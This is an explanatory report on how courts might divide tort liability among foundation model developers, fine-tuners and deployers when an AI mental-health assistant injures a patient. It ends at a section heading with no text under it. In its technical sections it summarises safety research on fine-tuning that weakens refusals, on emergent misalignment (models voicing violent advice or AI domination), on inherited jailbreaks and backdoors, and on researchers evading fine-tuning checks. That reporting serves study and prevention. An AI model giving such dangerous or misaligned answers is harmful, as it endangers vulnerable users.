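# Apportioning liability among foundation model developers, fine-tuners and deployers

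## The firms that build and adapt a model, and the questions liability law asks

A foundation model is an AI model, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Several firms often contribute to a product that runs on such a model. When the product injures someone, courts have to decide which of those firms must pay compensation and how to divide it among them. Lawyers call this division apportionment. The rules come mainly from tort law, which lets people recover money for wrongful injuries. Judges and legislatures developed most of these rules for physical goods such as cars and machine tools.

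The developer is the firm that trains a foundation model and releases it or sells access to it. A fine-tuner changes the model's behaviour by training it further on its own data. A deployer offers users a product or service that runs on the model, or uses the model in its own operations. "Upstream" means nearer to the original training, and "downstream" means nearer to the person who uses the product or is harmed by it.

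### From training to use

The chain also includes companies that supply computing power and training data, hubs that host models for others, and platforms that distribute finished applications, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025). One company may have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs a store for applications built on them. Many firms adapt models, partly because doing so is cheap. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research the paper cites. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year.

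*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, a second fine-tunes it and develops the app, and two unrelated hospitals provide the fine-tuning data.

A slightly different chain raises most of the legal problems in one case. A developer licenses a general-purpose language model to a second firm, the fine-tuner, which trains it further and sells the result as a mental-health assistant. A clinic deploys the assistant to its patients. One patient follows dangerous advice from the assistant and suffers injuries that result in a loss of $10 million.

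No firm in this chain has a full view of the risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how unevenly knowledge is spread among them. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use the models. Fine-tuners are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings in which harm occurs. The professional user, here the clinic, understands its own use best but may not know about failures that others found upstream. Commercial confidentiality prevents firms from sharing some of this knowledge. Other risks arise only when two firms' actions combine, so neither firm had anything to disclose.

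### How firms adapt a model

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an early survey, separates AI systems into those a firm builds in-house, those that call another firm's model through an API, and those a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. (An API is an interface through which one company's software sends requests to another's.) Apportioning liability matters only when more than one firm is involved, and in those cases how the model is adapted largely determines what each firm can see and control.

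The lightest method leaves the model's weights, the numerical values that training produces, unchanged. The adapting firm writes standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and it may add retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. It can also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or write programs that chain several model calls.

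A firm can also fine-tune a model through the developer's service. The fine-tuner uploads examples of the behaviour it wants, the developer runs the additional training on its own computers, and the fine-tuner gets access to the altered copy. Because the training and use both happen on the developer's systems, the developer can inspect the training examples and screen the finished model's inputs and outputs, although researchers have evaded both checks.

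With an open-weight model, the fine-tuner downloads the weights and trains them on computers it chooses. Williams and colleagues point out that this permits larger modifications and leaves the developer with less oversight. The fine-tuner may also be better able to find and correct the risks it has created than a firm working through an API, which can examine the model only from outside.

| Method | Developer | Adapting firm | Deployer |
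|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieval, with the model on the developer's servers | Can monitor requests within its privacy terms, add filters, update the model or withdraw access; may not know the setting of use | Controls the instructions, documents and tools; cannot see or alter the weights | Knows its users and decides how staff supervise the product |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Holds the weights; can also inspect the training examples and refuse the job | Chooses the examples and tests the result; never holds the weights | As above, but relies on the fine-tuner to explain what changed |
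| Fine-tuning of downloaded weights | Controls the original training, the decision to release and the licence terms; normally sees nothing afterwards and cannot recall copies | Holds the weights and controls further training, testing, filters and updates | As above; may also run the model on its own machines |

In the first row, the adapting firm and the deployer are often the same company. The clinic could have written its own instructions for a general-purpose model instead of relying on a fine-tuner.

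Fine-tuning also complicates the evidence. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with the ingredients of a blended soup. A fine-tuned model is like the soup, because an investigator cannot easily tell from the finished model alone which behaviour came from which contributor. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that courts will have to examine in detail how a firm modified a system and how the changes relate to the harm, which will make litigation longer and more expensive. They extend the point to models that a firm merely integrates into a larger application, but it seems weaker there. If the weights have not changed and the developer has kept that version, an expert can run it with and without the clinic's instructions and compare the answers.

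### What the patient would have to prove

An American plaintiff in the patient's position would probably rely on negligence, on strict product liability, or on both.

- *Negligence* is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the circumstances, where that failure causes harm. The fine-tuner might be negligent if it sold the assistant without testing how it responds to a patient in crisis.
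- *Strict product liability* makes the commercial seller of a defective product liable for the harm the defect causes, even if the seller took reasonable care.
- A *design defect* is a danger in the product's plan that affects every copy. Depending on the state, courts look for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, or compare the product with what an ordinary consumer would expect.
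- *Failure to warn* means that a firm gave no adequate warning of a risk that it knew of or should have known of.
- *Factual causation* normally requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defect or the careless act.
- *Foreseeability* limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable firm could have anticipated.

These theories overlap in practice. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint addressed to a California court, the plaintiff pleads design defect and failure to warn, each once as strict liability and once as negligence.

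Foreseeability is likely to help the developer most. Wang and colleagues observe that courts are generally reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose technology liable for what others do with it; telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. A language model has so many uses that its developer may not be able to anticipate most of them. This argument is weaker when the developer knows its customer's plans. A firm that licenses a model expressly for a mental-health assistant would struggle to argue that it could not foresee vulnerable patients using it, although it may still argue that it could not have foreseen the particular kind of answer the model gave.

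*Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025), a study of American law, explains that liability is hard to establish against both developers and deployers, partly because of difficulties of proof and requirements to show a defendant's knowledge or intent. Negligence and strict liability do not generally require intent, which is part of their appeal to plaintiffs.

### Whether software is a product

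Strict liability applies to products, and American courts have not settled whether software is one. *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog article on California law, notes that the doctrine traditionally covers tangible products and not services. Software fits neither category well. Many customers receive the same program, as with a manufactured good, but it is often delivered as an online service, and a chatbot's output is mostly words. Courts generally do not treat ideas or expression as products. In 2002 a federal court in Connecticut held that the video game Mortal Kombat was not a product in a lawsuit claiming it had inspired a stabbing, because the alleged harm came from the game's expressive content.

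The best-known ruling on a chatbot is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia brought the case after her 14-year-old son, who used the Character A.I. app, died by suicide. The company argued that product liability law does not cover services or intangible content, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, allowed the product claims to proceed. According to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026), the judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arose from ideas or expression within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for practitioners, places the decision in a line of cases that began with social media platforms. In these cases, courts look at how the software functions and how the company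 designed it.

*Garcia* is limited authority for the mental-health example. Judge Conway decided only that the allegations were sufficient for the case to continue, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. Her distinction also concerned a finished app. *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, describes the court as treating the company's language model as a product, which goes further than the wording Rinkerman reproduces. It is less certain how a court would classify a bare model that one business licenses to another, though the judge allowed a claim against Google as the alleged supplier of a component.

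Companies still contest this point. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing among other things that ChatGPT is not a product. In California, the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that families were still waiting in December 2026 to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible. The European Union has settled the question by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

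A plaintiff who loses on the product question may still win in negligence. SCOCAblog reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing platform features that harmed young users. Negligence is the more likely basis for a claim against the clinic in any case, because American courts usually treat medical care as a service.

### Who is liable, who shares, and who finally pays

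A finding that a firm is liable does not settle how much of the loss it will bear. Three questions need separate answers:

1. *Who is liable to the injured person?* The patient may have a valid claim against the developer, the fine-tuner, the clinic, or more than one of them.
2. *How do the liable firms divide the sum?* A firm that has paid more than its share can often claim contribution, which is reimbursement from the others who are liable.
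3. *Who finally bears the loss?* Contracts may shift it, a firm may recover it through higher prices, and a firm without money may not pay at all.

Suppose a jury finds all three firms liable for the $10 million and assigns 50% of the responsibility to the fine-tuner ($5 million), 30% to the developer ($3 million) and 20% to the clinic ($2 million). If the fine-tuner has only $1 million, $4 million of its share goes unpaid, and the rule for dividing damages determines whether the patient or the other two firms must absorb the shortfall. The licence might also contain an indemnity, a promise by the fine-tuner to repay whatever the developer has to pay. That clause would raise the fine-tuner's bill to $8 million and reduce the developer's to nothing, but a firm with $1 million cannot honour it. The developer may then charge all its customers more for access, so that other fine-tuners and clinics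 bear part of a loss they had no role in.

A common objection, which Reed and colleagues make about regulation, is that placing the full burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Keeping the questions apart helps answer this, because in tort a firm may owe the patient the entire sum and still recover most of it from the others. Wang and colleagues write that under American product liability law, everyone in the chain of commerce may be liable to the plaintiff, and the defendants then sort out who ultimately pays. The objection is strongest when the firm cannot recover from the others, for example because they are insolvent.

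The suits over ChatGPT offer little guidance on division between layers, since OpenAI both trained the model and offered it to the public. In the mental-health example the answers would depend on facts such as these:

- How the fine-tuner obtained the model. If it used the developer's service, the developer had a chance to inspect the training examples and to cut off access. If it downloaded the weights, the developer's opportunities largely ended at release.
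- Whether the original model gives the same dangerous advice. If it does, the fine-tuning may not be a factual cause of the injury. If the original model reliably refuses, suspicion falls on the later changes.
- What the fine-tuner altered, and what it tested before sale.
- What the developer knew and did. It might have promoted the model for health care or helped to build the assistant, or its licence might have prohibited medical use.
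- Which warnings reached the clinic. The developer may have disclosed a weakness to the fine-tuner, which then left it out of its own instructions.
- How the clinic used the assistant: whether a clinician reviewed conversations, whether patients in crisis could reach a person, and whether the clinic followed the fine-tuner's directions.
- Whether anyone updated the model after the clinic adopted it. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an upstream update can make downstream products behave unexpectedly.
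- Where the patient sues, and whether the courts there treat the assistant, or the model inside it, as a product.
- What the contracts provide, and what insurance and assets stand behind each firm.
- Whether surviving records identify the model and version that produced the advice. Without them the patient may be unable to show which developer to sue.

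## Which firm's choices cause a harm, and which could prevent it

In the mental-health example, the dangerous advice could come from the fine-tuner's training, a flaw already in the developer's model, or the way the clinic set up the assistant. Experiments have produced all three kinds of failure.

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can unintentionally undo part of that training, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 (cited by Williams and colleagues). In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They made 138 fine-tuned versions, each trained on 1,600 harmless examples. Most were made with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added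 weights. They then sent every version 288 harmful requests, such as one for instructions on robbing a bank. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions.

Training on general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. The table gives the share of harmful requests that four of the models complied with, before and after LoRA training.

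| Model | Original | After general instruction data | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

When Cao and colleagues trained all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights instead of using LoRA, compliance reached 54–84%. Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed the rate by as much as 26 points. A fine-tuner therefore has to test the finished model, since data and settings that were safe last time may not be safe again. It also can't assume that task data are harmless. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the same set of maths problems substantially damaged Llama-3.1-8B's refusals. The results presumably differ because the training settings or the tests did.

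A fine-tuner that tested only refusals and general ability would miss the failure most relevant to the clinic, which is an increase in wrong answers to medical questions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the models' replies in 1,617 real conversations (3,667 pairs of messages) to sound warmer while keeping their content, then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the result. On questions with checkable answers, the warm versions' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions and by 7.4 points on average across four tests. The gap reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Yet the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and scored about the same on most standard tests of ability.

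Ibrahim and colleagues also trained two of the models on cold, terse versions of the same replies. This caused little or no loss of accuracy, so warmth explains the errors better than fine-tuning in general does. Instructing the two models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, also made them less accurate, though the losses were smaller and less consistent. A clinic that writes its own instructions could therefore cause the problem without any fine-tuner. But the questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the experiment does not measure how often a warm assistant would mishandle a patient in crisis.

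### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on one kind of bad example can change a model's behaviour in areas the examples don't cover. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as violent advice or the view that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of unrelated test questions, while the original model gave none.

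Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the 20% figure comes from questions selected because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. They repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 5,400 code examples for the open models. They also trained another copy of each open model on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad code from that of fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o again misbehaved broadly, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so consistently. Both have more than 200 billion parameters.

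The fine-tuner can often avoid this failure without losing much of what the model learns about the task. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping earlier prevented the broad misbehaviour while keeping at least 90% of that learning. For GPT-4o, a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less, removed about three-quarters of the misbehaviour. With medical training data, the misbehaviour was harder to separate from learning the task, but early stopping still prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases.

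The effect is also less predictable than the headline result suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. The developer's model also matters. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

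### Flaws that survive adaptation

A developer's early choices can still affect a model's behaviour after extensive later training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in what their original training text contained about AI. One version learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well. All four then went through the same further training to turn them into chat assistants. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version with the added documents.

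A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI behaved better than the ordinary version after both received the same further training. Bad upstream data therefore do not always produce a bad product, so a plaintiff would need evidence about the particular model.

In one of two experiments on AI supply chains, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a downstream firm can reverse an upstream choice. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. The upstream models had a fairness constraint that limited how much the classification could vary with the photograph's background. Downstream training could undo the constraint, but the resulting models had a worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which worsened further as the upstream constraint grew stronger. The upstream constraint affected the achievable results more than the downstream constraint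 did.

The experiment used small image models and concerned a fairness constraint rather than a safety flaw. Still, it weakens one defence developers might raise, that the fine-tuner could simply have changed whatever it disliked. By making the change, the fine-tuner may lose something else that its product needs.

Security weaknesses can pass downstream too. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models inherit their original model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that further fine-tuning may erase, partly erase, preserve or redirect a hidden malicious behaviour.

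### Parts that pass their own tests and fail together

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database retrieves their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's moment of stress ends in a formal report, even though each component might pass a test of its own function. Experiments with AI agents in *Runaway Reaction* (2026) similarly show that individually harmless add-on skills can combine into harmful behaviour, to a degree that varies with the underlying model.

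Information can also deteriorate as it moves along the chain. In their other experiment, Hopkins and colleagues simulated systems in which models pass their outputs to one another and each firm explains only its own model. The explanations estimate how small changes in the input would alter the output. Combining them gave a different account of the whole system from the one an expert with full access would produce, and the gap grew with the number of layers and the number of suppliers at each layer. For a simple chain of *d* models, the researchers prove an upper limit on the expected squared error:

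error at the end ≤ C^(d−1) × error at the start + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

C and K are constants that depend on the models and on how precisely each firm estimates its explanation. If C is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The result is only suggestive for the clinic, because the simulation used small networks and artificial data, and a written safety warning is not a numerical explanation. But it shows how the last firm in a chain could receive a misleading account even if every supplier reported in good faith.

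### Who can afford which safeguard

The developer has the most expensive options. Each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, for a model far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Adding the helpful documents only during the last tenth of the original training captured most of the benefit and would need much less computing. Williams and colleagues describe upstream developers as generally well resourced.

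A developer that runs a fine-tuning service also decides which safeguards its customers can use. Schreiber and Goldstein could not apply early stopping to GPT-4o because they had no access to intermediate versions of the model. A fine-tuner in that position could reasonably argue that the developer had withheld the easiest precaution.

Most of the fine-tuner's safeguards take little effort. The refusal test that Cao and colleagues used needs a few hundred requests, short answers and another model to judge them. *RefusalGuard* describes a training method that preserves refusals much better than standard fine-tuning and performs competitively on the task. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents software for auditing and repairing fine-tuned models, calls the fine-tuner "the party best positioned to measure and repair" lost safety training. That seems right for changes in refusals, which a before-and-after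 test can reveal. It is less convincing for an inherited flaw that the fine-tuner has no reason to look for.

The deployer can rarely retrain the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for finished open-weight models, aimed at organisations that must decide whether to deploy, block or patch a model without knowing exactly how the supplier made it. Its tests cover only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Staff supervision is more realistic for a small clinic, which can also refuse to buy a product if the supplier will not share its test results.

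### What records and repeated runs can prove

To investigate the patient's injury, an expert would want to replay the conversation. That requires the exact version of each model, the clinic's instructions, any documents the software retrieved, the settings and the full exchange. Because language models usually generate text partly at random, the expert must repeat each run many times and compare how often dangerous advice appears. The table shows hypothetical rates from such a test.

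| Original model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model with the clinic's instructions | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20% | Fine-tuning introduced most of the danger |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | The flaw came from the original model, and the fine-tuner did not remove it |
| 1% | 1% | 20% | The clinic's instructions triggered the danger |

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows what fine-tuning changed, but a negligence claim usually concerns a particular careless act, such as using bad training data. The better comparison is then a copy fine-tuned on good data, like the secure-code models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) includes a matched harmless control for each kind of harmful fine-tuning, and it measures the change from the original model so as not to blame fine-tuning for behaviour that was already there. *Inherited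 Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) recommends comparing the original and fine-tuned models on the same inputs before deployment, which would give a fine-tuner evidence from before any dispute began.

Testing the developer's contribution is harder, because repeating a large model's original training without one ingredient would be extremely expensive. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate a training stage's effect without retraining. The effect is defined as the finished model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage. For a language model trained in three stages to detect toxic comments, the estimates correlated with the results of actual retraining at 0.86 to 0.98. For a model that classified photographs of faces, the correlations were only 0.55 to 0.84. The possible error grows exponentially with the amount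 of training after a stage, so the developer's stages, which come first, are the hardest to assess. The method also needs detailed training records, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

If the product is an agent that works through many steps, investigators must also find where the failure began. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had experts label the responsible component and the decisive step. With complete logs, an automated method found the component 65.9% of the time and the step 30.3%. Without the inputs that each component received, the figures fell to 56% and 19%. Rerunning the system from suspect points raised accuracy on the step to 33.3%. Methods are improving, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports finding the exact step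 55.2% of the time, though not necessarily on comparable failures.

These methods need inputs that separate firms may not keep or share. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, but legislators have delayed the obligations for these systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

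Even an accurate label does not settle who is at fault. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the checker if it was supposed to catch an earlier error and missed it. In the clinic, this convention would attribute the whole failure to a clinician who overlooked the dangerous advice, even though the fine-tuner's product generated it. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that finding where a failure began does not show whether a proposed change would have fixed it.

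Counterfactual tests are least helpful for dividing damages when both layers were necessary for the harm. Suppose the original model gives dangerous advice in 1% of runs and the fine-tuned model in 20%, but a rival developer's model with the same fine-tuning does so in only 2%. Leaving out the fine-tuning lowers the rate by 19 points, and switching to the rival's model lowers it by 18. These effects add up to 37 points, almost twice the 20% rate, so they cannot be used as shares of the $10 million.

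The experiments suggest that such cases will be common. The instruction data that raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance to at least 34% left Qwen3-32B's at 22% or less, and the insecure code that caused broad misbehaviour in DeepSeek-V3.1 had no consistent effect on most of the other models. An expert could tell the court that either firm might have prevented the injury, but the court would need another basis for dividing the damages, such as how careless each firm was or how much prevention would have cost it.

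## When the supplier of a component answers for the finished product

Before a court divides damages between the developer and the fine-tuner, the developer will probably argue that it owes the patient nothing, because it supplied only a part and another firm made the product. American courts have often heard this argument from makers of valves, switches and chemicals. Under the component-supplier rule, a part's maker is liable for the finished product only if the part was defective or the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product.

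The usual wording of the rule comes from section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, writes Restatements to summarise case law. Section 5 governs only where a state's courts accept it, because Restatements are not statutes.

### The two routes to liability

Section 5 applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute components. Such a business is liable for harm from the finished product in either of two situations:

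1. The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and the product's defect causes the harm.

Justice Frank Drowota (2001) adopted this wording for the Tennessee Supreme Court in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation*, after finding that every court to face the question had accepted the rule. Davis was clearing scrap metal from a press at Sharp's microwave oven factory in Memphis when a colleague restarted the line and the press crushed his hand. Komatsu had fitted each press with a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stops the line when something interrupts the beam. But another company, Orii, had designed the line's layout to Sharp's specifications and placed a robot inside the beam of the last press,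 so the line could run only with that curtain switched off.

Davis's own expert criticised the production line rather than the press on its own. The federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, even though a Komatsu technician had installed the presses. A developer would be in a similar position if a customer had to disable the model's safeguards to make its own product work.

The second route depends on whether the supplier participated substantially, and the official comments to section 5 give examples. A buyer may ask the supplier to design a component specially for the product, or to help change the product so the component fits. The supplier may also play a substantial role in deciding which component suits the product best. Building a component to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical service or advice on its own.

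Knowing the buyer's plans does not count as participation either. In *Kellar v. Inductotherm*, a Tennessee case that Drowota discusses, a furnace maker knew how its customer meant to install the furnace. The installation left an open pit, and a worker fell in. The court ruled for the furnace maker because the customer had created the danger. Under section 5, foresight alone would not make the developer of the mental-health assistant's underlying model liable if the model was sound, even if the developer had licensed it expressly for that use.

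The wording of the second route varies by state. In Ohio, according to Porter Wright's *Ohio Court of Appeals reaffirms component parts doctrine*, the supplier must have built or assembled the finished product or substantially participated in designing it. Ohio's test seems harder to prove than participation in fitting one component into the design.

Much of what AI developers do for customers lies near the boundary between giving technical advice and participating in the product's design. Providing standard documentation and a support line looks like advice, while having engineers choose the training examples for a mental-health assistant, or redesign its crisis procedure around the model, looks like participation. Recommending one model over another is harder to classify, because it is advice but also helps determine which component is used.

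Liability is also harder to assign when the developer offers fine-tuning as a service, because the developer runs the training that changes the weights. If the fine-tuner picks the examples and the developer only processes them, the developer can argue that it built the model to the fine-tuner's specification.

### Why courts limit suppliers' liability

In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a metal fabricator was not strictly liable for a tank it had built to the plans it was given. The tank was for a coffee-decaffeination system and had no safety devices, and hot liquid spilled from it and burned a worker. The court reasoned that the tank became dangerous only once the plant's owner had built it into the larger system without those devices. It made an exception for specifications so obviously dangerous that no reasonable firm would follow them.

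That exception could apply to a developer that runs a fine-tuning service and screens the training examples. If those examples are full of replies encouraging self-harm, the developer can't easily rely on the customer's instructions. The exception is less likely to apply to harmless-looking data that happen to weaken a model's refusals, since nobody would see the danger by reading them.

The drafters of section 5 considered it unjust and inefficient to hold a supplier liable for a design it had no role in, because the supplier would need enough expertise to review the decisions of a firm already responsible for the product. A federal appeals court, in a passage that Drowota quotes, added that suppliers would have to hire machine-design experts to study other companies' systems. A Pennsylvania federal court thought that the drawbacks of supplier liability, including lost innovation, outweighed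 the benefit of giving injured people "an additional pocket to look to for recovery".

Warnings are especially expensive to provide for a component with many uses. A supplier that had to research and write them for every application might spend more on them than on making the component, and a cheap, useful material could disappear from the market.

These reasons apply unevenly to AI. A developer with thousands of business customers can't study each one's product as a consulting engineer would. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers may already monitor requests, within its privacy terms, and can test many customers' versions automatically. It needs far less additional information than a steel supplier does. A developer that has released its weights is more like the steel supplier, because it usually doesn't know who is using them.

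The rule also assumes that the buyer knows its own product better than the supplier does. The buyer often does know more about the setting, as the fine-tuner should about mental-health care. It is much less certain that a small fine-tuner understands how additional training changes a language model.

Lawsuits over jaw implants show how harsh the rule can be for an injured person. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made implants with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down in patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, and courts in many states ruled against them. DuPont had told Vitek that it made Teflon for industrial use and that Vitek must rely on its own medical judgment. Drowota cites several of these decisions as authority for the component rule. In 1998 Congress went further by passing the Biomaterials Access Assurance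 Act, which protects many suppliers of materials and parts for implants. Legislators feared that suppliers would otherwise stop selling to device makers.

An AI developer whose licence prohibits medical use could make a similar argument, but it would be less persuasive if the developer's sales staff had been trying to sell to clinics.

### Raw materials and expert buyers

Section 5 covers both raw materials and manufactured parts, according to Thompson Coe's *Component Suppliers*, a lawyer's talk on the rule. The difference matters when a plaintiff tries to prove a component defective. According to the official comments, a basic raw material such as sand or gravel cannot have a defective design, and using the wrong sand in a building is the builder's mistake.

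A supplier can be liable for harm from the finished product if the material it supplied was contaminated. Fischer (2002), a law professor at the University of Missouri, gives the example of a supplier of coffee beans containing arsenic, which would be liable for the poisoning even though another firm roasted and sold the coffee. He adds that courts seldom hold suppliers of raw materials liable.

Suppliers can also invoke the buyer's expertise. Under the comments to section 5, a supplier has no duty to warn the buyer or the final consumer when a sophisticated buyer uses a component for a special purpose it is unsuited to. California's Supreme Court described a related defence in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), which concerned a supplier of raw asbestos, a material dangerous in itself. The supplier of such a material can leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn end users, but only if the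 supplier actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to do so.

The comments leave open what happens when the buyer lacks expertise and does not know the risk, and the supplier knows both facts. Many fine-tuners may be in that position. Suppose a developer's own tests show that fine-tuning on warm, sympathetic replies makes the model less accurate on medical questions, and the developer sells its fine-tuning service to a five-person start-up without mentioning the result. The developer would find it hard to argue that it relied on the buyer's expertise. That defence is much stronger if the research is public and the fine-tuner employs machine-learning engineers.

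The California Supreme Court set out another limit on the component rule in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016). Flavio Ramos alleged that fumes and dust from the metals, plaster and minerals he handled at a company that made metal parts had caused a lung disease. The suppliers argued that they had sold only raw materials. The court allowed the suit to continue because the materials themselves, rather than a finished product, had allegedly injured Ramos while his employer used them as intended.

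By analogy, the developer could not raise the component defence against a fine-tuner's employee who was harmed while testing the developer's model. The patient's case is different because the patient used the finished assistant. But if the clinic had only written a page of instructions for a general-purpose chatbot, the patient could argue that the chatbot was the finished product and the developer its maker. Courts have not said how much a customer must add before the model becomes a component.

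### Dangers that come from added parts

A component can be harmless until someone attaches another company's part to it. Asbestos litigation has produced most of the law on whether the component's supplier must warn about the added part. Manufacturers sold metal pumps and valves to the US Navy, and other companies supplied much of the asbestos insulation, gaskets and packing that went on or inside them.

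In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the family of a sailor who died of an asbestos-related cancer sued the makers of valves and pumps on his ship. The California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers. It held that a company is not liable for harm from another manufacturer's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm, or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combined use. A company that meets neither condition is not liable even if it could have foreseen the combination.

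The US Supreme Court took a different approach for maritime cases in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). As Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* describes, the defendants' "bare-metal" pumps, blowers and turbines needed asbestos insulation or parts to work as intended. The Court held that a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. A product "requires" a part if the manufacturer directs customers to add it, if the manufacturer sells the product with a similar part that will need replacing, or if the product would be useless without it.

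*DeVries* binds courts only in maritime cases, though New York's highest court had adopted a similar duty in 2016. Either decision would rarely help the patient, because a general-purpose chat model does not require the fine-tuner's training data to work. The patient's argument is stronger if the developer sells a bare model that is useful only after further training, or instructs customers to connect a particular search tool that returns unreliable medical pages. Even then, the fine-tuner may already know of the danger.

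### What "defective in itself" could mean for a model

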